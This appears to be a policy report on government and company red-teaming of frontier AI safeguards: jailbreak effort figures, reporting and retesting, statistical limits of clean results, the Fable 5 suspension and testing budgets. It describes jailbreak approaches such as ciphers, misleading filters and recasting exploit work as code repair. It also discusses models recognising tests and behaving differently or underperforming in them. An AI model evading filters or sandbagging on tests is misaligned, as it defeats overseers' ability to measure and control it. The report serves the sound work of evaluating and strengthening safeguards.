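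An agent may need to take hundreds of steps to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.6 first had to show that a jailbreak worked on several examples, and OpenAI then tried the promising ones on long tasks. The universal jailbreak that AISI found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests that took an agent several turns.

Luck can also mislead testers. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models they had originally beaten, many failed.

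### Checking that the answers are right

Some answers obtained with a jailbreak will leave out an essential step, give a made-up chemical property or contain attack code that doesn't run. An automated grader that looks for forbidden subjects will count these as successes, and so may a tester who doesn't know the field.

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example by forcing the model to work through heavily disguised text. OpenAI checked for this by running the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its ability. With the filters on, the model solved 10.0% using the same jailbreak. If OpenAI had tested only with the filters on, it could not have told whether the filters were stopping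 the attack or the jailbreak was confusing the model.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines this question with a larger collection of attacks. Its 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, from expert red-teamers at AISI and its American counterpart, and from academic papers. Nineteen disguise the text with a cipher, the kind of attack one might expect to reduce the model's ability most.

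Answers in biology and chemistry are harder to check because testers can't run them to see whether they work, so a specialist has to read them. In its capability tests, AISI scores laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and any set that scores below 5 lacks at least one component essential for success. A language model does the scoring, and AISI has tried selected instructions in a real laboratory to check the scores. A safeguard test could use the same approach, with the automated grader sorting the answers and specialists reading those that matter most. The specialists should also read some of the answers the grader rejected, to see whether any were correct.

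### Recording the effort

Since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it reported on, the more useful measurement is how hard each one was to find. AISI usually gives this as the hours its experts needed. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, calls this "a pretty rough metric", and the hours can't be read directly as the time a criminal would need. Here are the figures AISI and OpenAI have published:

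| Period | Target | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Biological misuse, older of two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes |
| 2024–25 | Biological misuse, newer of the two models | Over 7 hours |
| 2025 | Biological misuse, one model | About 5 hours |
| 2025 | Other harmful requests, same model | About 10 minutes |
| 2025 | Biological misuse, recent models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
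| April 2026 | Cyber misuse, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | Cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 | Often "within hours" |

The rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours reflects progress, but the gap between biological and other requests shows how narrow that progress was in 2025. Someone who read only the biological result would have thought the model well defended, even though its safeguards against other harmful requests could be broken within minutes.

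The 2026 figures can't simply be added to the same trend, because they concern cyber misuse and AISI's access varied between tests. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve, so six hours of work in 2026 may also produce a stronger attack than six hours in 2025.

Besides the hours spent, a useful log should include the number of testers and their experience, the computing power and number of requests they used, any earlier work they built on, what the developer told them, and how many flags they triggered in the developer's monitoring. By the end of AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in the summer of 2025, developing a universal jailbreak triggered a large number of flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, but an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. A log that left out the flags would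 have made the product look easier to misuse than it was.

### Reporting the flaw and waiting for the fix

The testers report privately to the developer, who needs enough detail to reproduce the attack, including the exact text, the model's version and settings, and how often the attack worked. A vague report can lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

Testers can report each flaw when they find it or wait until the end of the test. Immediate reports give the developer more time to fix flaws, but any fix made during the test changes the system, so later results apply to a different version from earlier ones. The team should therefore finish testing before it reports flaws if the purpose is to measure one version, but reporting quickly matters more if the purpose is to improve the safeguards before release.

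In 2025, AISI and OpenAI chose to work quickly. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and gave some of its filters further training. AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without any filter checking it. Testing the model and its filters separately might never have revealed these faults.

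CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led to faster fixes. OpenAI corrected the weaknesses within one business day of the report. Two of them were flaws in ordinary software, which is usually easier to repair than an AI system.

AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters, before and after release. At the busiest times, the teams were in touch every day. The testers found that false claims in the text could mislead the filters and that disguised requests could slip past them. Anthropic patched particular weaknesses and made the filters better at recognising disguised material. One universal jailbreak was harder to fix. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response, because a patch for that jailbreak alone would have left them open to related attacks.

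Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, and both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the work substantially strengthened the company's biological safeguards. The repairs are specific enough to be convincing evidence that the testing helped, but neither company published a measurement of how much harder its safeguards had become to break.

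### Testing again

The retest should begin with the original jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's repairs reduced the success rate of its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym from 10.0% to 0%. The repairs stopped that attack, but this result doesn't show how well the system would resist a new one. AISI expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

The team therefore has to search again, including in areas the developer did not try to repair. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A retest of biology alone would have shown only the improvement.

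Rerunning old attacks on a new model helps check whether old weaknesses have returned. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retested it with the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and began a new round of red-teaming. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The retest should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop almost any jailbreak by making the model refuse too much. OpenAI said the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could hinder legitimate users. If a fix leaves security staff unable to do their jobs, the developer will probably have to loosen it, and the testers will need to check the looser version too.

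A simple configuration mistake can undermine a retest. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several changes and sent a new version for testing, but a configuration problem in that version meant AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's other outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked the serious cyber jailbreaks they had found, but that doesn't show whether it would have stopped AISI's. Before a retest, the developer and the testers should check that the version being tested has the same configuration that customers will get.

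The release date often determines when the cycle stops. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* observes that AISI missed the early tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and so lost the chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Testing after release can still help. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent when it was already public, and OpenAI repaired them within a day, but customers and anyone trying to misuse the product had access to it in the meantime.

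## Judging what a red-team result shows

AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so readers learn very little from hearing that it has broken another one. A result becomes useful when the testers also report how much effort the jailbreak took, how skilled they were, which harm it made possible, how often it worked and how quickly the developer fixed the vulnerability.

Leaving out one of these details can change what a result seems to mean. The UK government described AISI's rise from ten minutes to seven hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but did not say that it applied only to certain categories of malicious request. The kind of model also matters, since Davies says open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

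### What a clean result can rule out

If testers try to jailbreak a model 300 times and fail every time, the success rate may still be above zero. An attack that works once in a thousand tries will fail 300 times in a row about 74% of the time.

If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of 1%, and testers would need about 3,000 to lower the bound to 0.1%.

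Even a 0.1% success rate offers little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. Someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The 3/n bound assumes independent attempts, so it describes someone who keeps repeating the testers' attacks and learns nothing. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance of working than their first. Once an attack works they can reuse it, and if they post it online, other people can start with a jailbreak that works most of the time.

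Testers' failed attempts also tend to resemble one another. If the 300 attempts were variations on ten ideas, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. An average can also hide differences between tasks. In the Gray Swan competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and participants broke it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. An attacker who can choose the scenario will succeed much more often than the average.

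Similar arithmetic applies to hours of testing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external red teams had spent 1,000 hours on its Fable 5 model without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, this result is compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for one tester. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a larger total, thousands of hours, which would lower the maximum rate. It also says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

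### From attacker effort to risk

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends not only on how many hours a jailbreak takes, but also on how many people would put in those hours and what they could do afterwards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these into one estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who would have to work for more than two weeks to have a chance of causing large-scale harm.

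The developer first gives its red team a list of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets the model to answer over time. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards.

The developer tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time, rather than banning them, because real bans would keep interrupting the search. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. This would make better use of results like those from AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, when the testers triggered many flags but kept their accounts.

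Specialists in the threat then estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D) and how long attackers are willing to keep going. Capability tests help them estimate p(t), the chance of succeeding after time t. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how the attackers' willingness to spend time is distributed. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards reduce it by making the work take longer. If an attacker needs r answers, can use Q a day and spends E(r) days getting past the safeguards, a project that would have taken r/Q days takes r/Q + E(r).

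Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Ten people a year start an attempt. Each needs 100 answers from the model and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days. The safeguards add 60 days. Half would persist for 20 days, but only one in 20 would persist for 80. A tenth of those who finish succeed, so the safeguards cut expected successes from 0.5 a year to 0.05. If attackers would have succeeded 0.02 times a year without the model, the protected model adds 0.03 successes a year, or about one every 33 years. The developer multiplies that 0.03 by D and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

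The estimate must also allow for safeguards that suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak appears after release. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit, because novices still need time to carry out their projects. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore stay below the limit. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, and acknowledge that this response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The method is therefore probably unsuitable for many cyberattacks and better suited to slow biological projects.

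Some other premises are weaker than the repair time. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a and D are the hardest to estimate because they come from expert judgement about rare events. The method is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards on the same model, because a and D are the same for both and cancel out. In the example above, the safeguards reduce the expected harm tenfold whether ten or a thousand people a year make an attempt.

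That comparison still assumes a fixed number of attempts. A helpful model could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a well-publicised jailbreak could attract more. If attempts rose from 10 to 50 a year, the expected number of successes in the example would rise from 0.05 to 0.25, even if the safeguards worked as well as before. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

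Another premise is that the red-teamers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for. It is easy to find red-teamers more skilled than any one novice, but a novice can also use a jailbreak that an expert has published. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, with testers free to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. A developer that stops testing at launch can't rely on their argument, even if the figures in it were right then.

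### Models that recognise tests

The safety case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues defended this premise partly by saying that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That defence is weaker now that an agent in an AISI sandbox has identified the institute by name. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to cheat, though it doesn't show that the model has cheated.

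A model's safeguards look stronger than they are if it refuses more often in a test than in real use, and the model looks less capable than it is if it does worse on dangerous tasks in a test than it could. If it helps more readily because the scenario seems fake, testers should still take the result seriously, because an attacker can present a real request as an exercise. Testers should be more suspicious of reassuring results than of worrying ones, since a worrying result at least shows that the model can behave that way.

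A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this affects some kinds of test more than others. A standard list of exam-style questions looks artificial, while a red-teamer using the ordinary product can look much like any other customer. Filters that only sort text into allowed and forbidden also have less scope to change their behaviour than the main model does. Testers can check for the problem by putting the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If the responses differ greatly, the setting matters. If they don't differ, the model may be behaving consistently, or it may have recognised both as tests.

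### Capability tests that stop too soon

A model can also fail a capability test because the testers didn't try hard enough. This matters most when a developer wants to release a model without strong safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do enough damage to need special protection, while in a control case, the developer accepts that it could and relies on safeguards. If a capability test understates what the model can do, an inability case has no other support.

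Long tasks are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. Kimi K3, for instance, completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A model with a 10% success rate has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, so another set of ten could easily have shown no complete attack. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative here, because every attempt contributes to it.

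Testers should keep increasing the computing budget until the scores level off, and report the score at each budget level. Repeating a test more times won't make up for a budget that is too small.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

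On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

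The formal directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

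#### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and gives the best public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at fixing software.

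Anthropic gives a similar account but adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could produce the demonstration. This is strong evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, though it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

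Other companies may have found something more serious. Axios reports that at least five besides Amazon called officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five others found a workaround that gave them access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That claim contradicts both Anthropic and Moussouris. If it is true, her analysis of the Amazon report covers only part of the evidence.

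#### The government's reasons

The directive did not explain its security concern in detail. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Officials also said competing models posed no such threat, because none was as capable as Mythos.

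David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, put more weight on how Anthropic had responded. He said the government had asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source for a further reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company.

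The government gave its fullest public account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, testified to a House committee. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the government was more worried about the model's underlying abilities than about its safeguards. In that case, the jailbreak would have prompted the directive without being the main reason for it.

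#### The objections

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he says the government has set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. The number of signatures is evidence of how much defenders value these models. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report.

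Some critics doubted the government's motives or its legal authority. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions how the directive fits the export rules, since it required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any particular output as controlled technology. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the directive, and said the law did not require them to.

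#### How it ended

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards.

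Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The filter therefore fixed the reported problem in Fable 5 but probably did little to reduce what an attacker could do.

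### What a single jailbreak can justify

A single jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but its seriousness depends on what the model then provides. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. They can raise the total if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores CJS-0 regardless of the other three factors. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score CJS-0.

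The company that wrote the scale had just lost its main product over a disputed jailbreak, so it had an interest in how the scale rated jailbreaks. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. But the comparison gets more lenient as AI models improve. Each developer can point out that its competitors' models do the same thing, and nobody is held responsible for the danger the models create together. A government should therefore track what attackers can do with all the available models, as well as what each new one adds.

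A narrow jailbreak justifies a private report, a repair and a search for related weaknesses. Suspending a model requires evidence that the jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and that they could use it before the developer fixes the weakness. Clymer and colleagues also treat restricting access as an extreme measure, for cases where repairs can't keep the risk below the agreed limit.

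The public evidence on Fable 5 doesn't meet that standard. The government may have had better evidence from the other companies or from its intelligence agencies. It also had a reasonable case for a short pause, because on the first day nobody could be sure that a narrow jailbreak of such a capable model wouldn't lead to a universal one. But a pause should apply to everyone while testers investigate, and the directive restricted users by nationality. As written, it would have left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak while shutting out security teams in allied countries.

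The episode may also make future red-teaming harder. In Nolan's report for Fortune, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. If one disputed finding can take a product off the market, developers have a reason to give outside testers less access, and competitors have a reason to exaggerate minor jailbreaks. Proposals for mandatory vetting would have to address both incentives by specifying in advance what evidence justifies a suspension and who checks it.

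## What a government test costs and what the testing bodies have

A thorough test of one frontier model needs people who can attack AI systems, specialists who can tell whether an answer about a pathogen or a network would work, and engineers who build the test environment. Some of the specialists need security clearance, because the details of a credible threat are often secret. The team also needs computing power, secure facilities, access to the model and enough time to test it before release.

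### What one test uses up

Staff are the largest expense. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, puts the full cost of one technical employee at CAISSI at about $350,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. At that rate, some recent pieces of testing work would cost roughly the following:

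| Work | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| One expert for six hours, the time AISI needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5 | $1,200 |
| Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range | $2,000 |
| Four engineers for five months, the time AISI took to build Zero Energy | $580,000 |
| An automated search for jailbreaks as large as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 | $700,000 |
| 5,000 hours of expert work, as in OpenAI's 2025 tests of its biological safeguards | $1 million |
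| Twenty unpublished software flaws for a hard cyber test | $1–2 million |

These estimates assume a team of four, a set of 20 flaws and a price of $1 an hour for each chip in the automated search. Under any reasonable assumptions, though, finding one jailbreak or running a finished test costs far less than building a new test or searching long enough that failing to find a jailbreak is informative.

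Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that someone asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who heads EquiStamp, says that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but AISI's agents had open internet access when they attacked real organisations in July.

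Computing costs depend on how long testers let a model try. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheapest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, but an agent that fails keeps adding to the bill until it reaches its limit. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on earlier ranges, it set the limit at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving at that point, so testers who want to know the most a model can do have no obvious place to stop. AISI has released a free tool called optstop that reduces unnecessary testing by continuing a test where the result is uncertain and stopping it where the estimate is already precise.

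With money, a testing body can get computing power and commercial contractors quickly, but hiring staff takes longer. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for 34 new posts at the centre but expects only 25 full-time years of work from them in 2027, because it assumes a quarter of the staff time will be lost to vacancies. The posts include two senior specialists in offensive hacking, at $143,913 and $169,279 a year. IFP thinks the government would have to exceed its normal pay limit to compete with industry for senior researchers. New staff who need a security clearance may wait months for it.

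Testers depend on the developer for access and time, however large their budget. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because the companies control access, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

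A usage limit hinders testing most when the test window is short. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At that rate, 12 runs one after another would have taken more than a week, so AISI must have run several at once. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median of 42.6 hours, so a tester who could run only one copy at a time would finish two attempts in four days.

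### CAISSI's money, staff and output

Sources put CAISI's 2026 budget at either $10 million or $15 million. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to the agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the same figure for the centre. IFP also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The centre received the loan over two years, so IFP adds about half of it to the 2026 budget, for a total of $15 million.

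NIST's submission lists a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernisation in 2025, which is probably the first part of that loan. The loan won't recur, so $10 million is a better guide to what the centre can rely on, though the words "up to" make that a maximum. The centre may also have to wait before it can spend money that Congress has appropriated. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation to NIST's advisers, includes a timeline with an executive branch review of the 2026 spending plan after the appropriation became law.

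For 2027 the White House requested $27 million, an increase of $16 million over the base of $11 million. About $5 million of the increase would go to pay and benefits, and another $5 million to outside research contracts and services. NIST expects the increase to raise the number of test reports the centre publishes from four to eight in 2027 and from five to 12 in 2029. That is $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but a single test costs less because the money would also pay for research and for tests the centre keeps private.

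Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. A temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House bill would give $725 million to NIST's research account, which pays for the centre. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that this is $119 million less than before, excluding local projects. An increase for CAISSI would therefore probably mean deeper cuts elsewhere in NIST.

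The centre also has no permanent basis in law. In June the House science committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre that basis and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

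NIST's AI programme had 93 authorised posts in 2026, and CAISI is only one part of it. Even so, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their existing agreements. The new agreements gave the centre more models to test on the same budget, and it soon lost some of the staff it needed for the testing.

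Its leadership changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become director in April. The administration removed him after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. ABC News also reports staff departures, without saying how many. A larger budget would not solve this problem by itself. Much of the expertise in frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and researchers will hesitate to leave for a government job if they can be removed over ties to their former employer.

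The centre has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It may still be testing models and passing the results to officials, but without the reports other testers can't learn from its methods or check its conclusions, and nobody outside can tell whether those 40 evaluations were thorough. SecureWorld argues that the number of evaluations matters less than whether they change what companies release.

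Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

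### AISI's money, staff and output

ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million a year. AISI employs about 250 people, so its budget is around $320,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. IFP allows more than that for an American technical employee, even before computing costs.

AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. CAISI's figure of more than 40 counts evaluations, which may include several of the same system, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Neither shows how much effort went into each system or evaluation. AISI's budget also pays for research and for building tools and cyber ranges, so dividing it by the number of systems would give a misleading cost per test.

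AISI's larger budget did not stop Anthropic from withholding models, or prevent the pause in AISI's riskiest cyber tests after July's incident.

### What a fully funded US centre would cost

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what CAISSI needs. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the centre, and grouped them into four kinds of work. It then estimated the staff for each, drawing on interviews with members of leading testing organisations and on staffing at comparable bodies such as AISI. For a centre able to do all of the work, the annual costs are:

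- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run tests and monitor progress in AI
- $10.2 million to share findings, work with industry and shape international standards
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government

These add up to $52 million. Managers and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, then adds 10% of the result for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

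IFP also describes a limited centre costing $26 million a year. It would run a core set of tests on new American and foreign models, covering cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and would check Chinese models for hidden backdoors and propaganda. It could write basic standards and meet with industry twice a year. The $84 million version could run many more tests, more often. It would also have enough staff to work closely with the intelligence agencies, take a leading part in international standards, and help set up a centre where banks, utilities and others could share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

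The $27 million the White House requested would therefore pay for roughly the limited centre. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made testing more urgent.

IFP's estimate has some weaknesses. It applies one salary to all staff, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff. Under its percentages, the limited centre would have about $1.8 million a year for computing. One automated search on the scale of OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 would use about 40% of that at $1 per chip-hour, unless the developer provided the computing. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of government spending as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in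 a large country as in a small one.

IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could find some of the money without a new appropriation from Congress. NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of its research account, and the department has a fund for one-off expenses that is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. One-off money suits equipment or an urgent round of testing better than hiring, since few specialists will leave a secure job for a post with one year of funding.

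### How long a test stays useful

IFP expects the centre to need most of its engineers early on, to build the tests. It says the finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", and the engineers can move on to other work, such as running them. AISI's experience with cyber ranges in 2026 contradicts this.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. When The Decoder reported AISI's results for GPT-5.5, no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's attack simulations, The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

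AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

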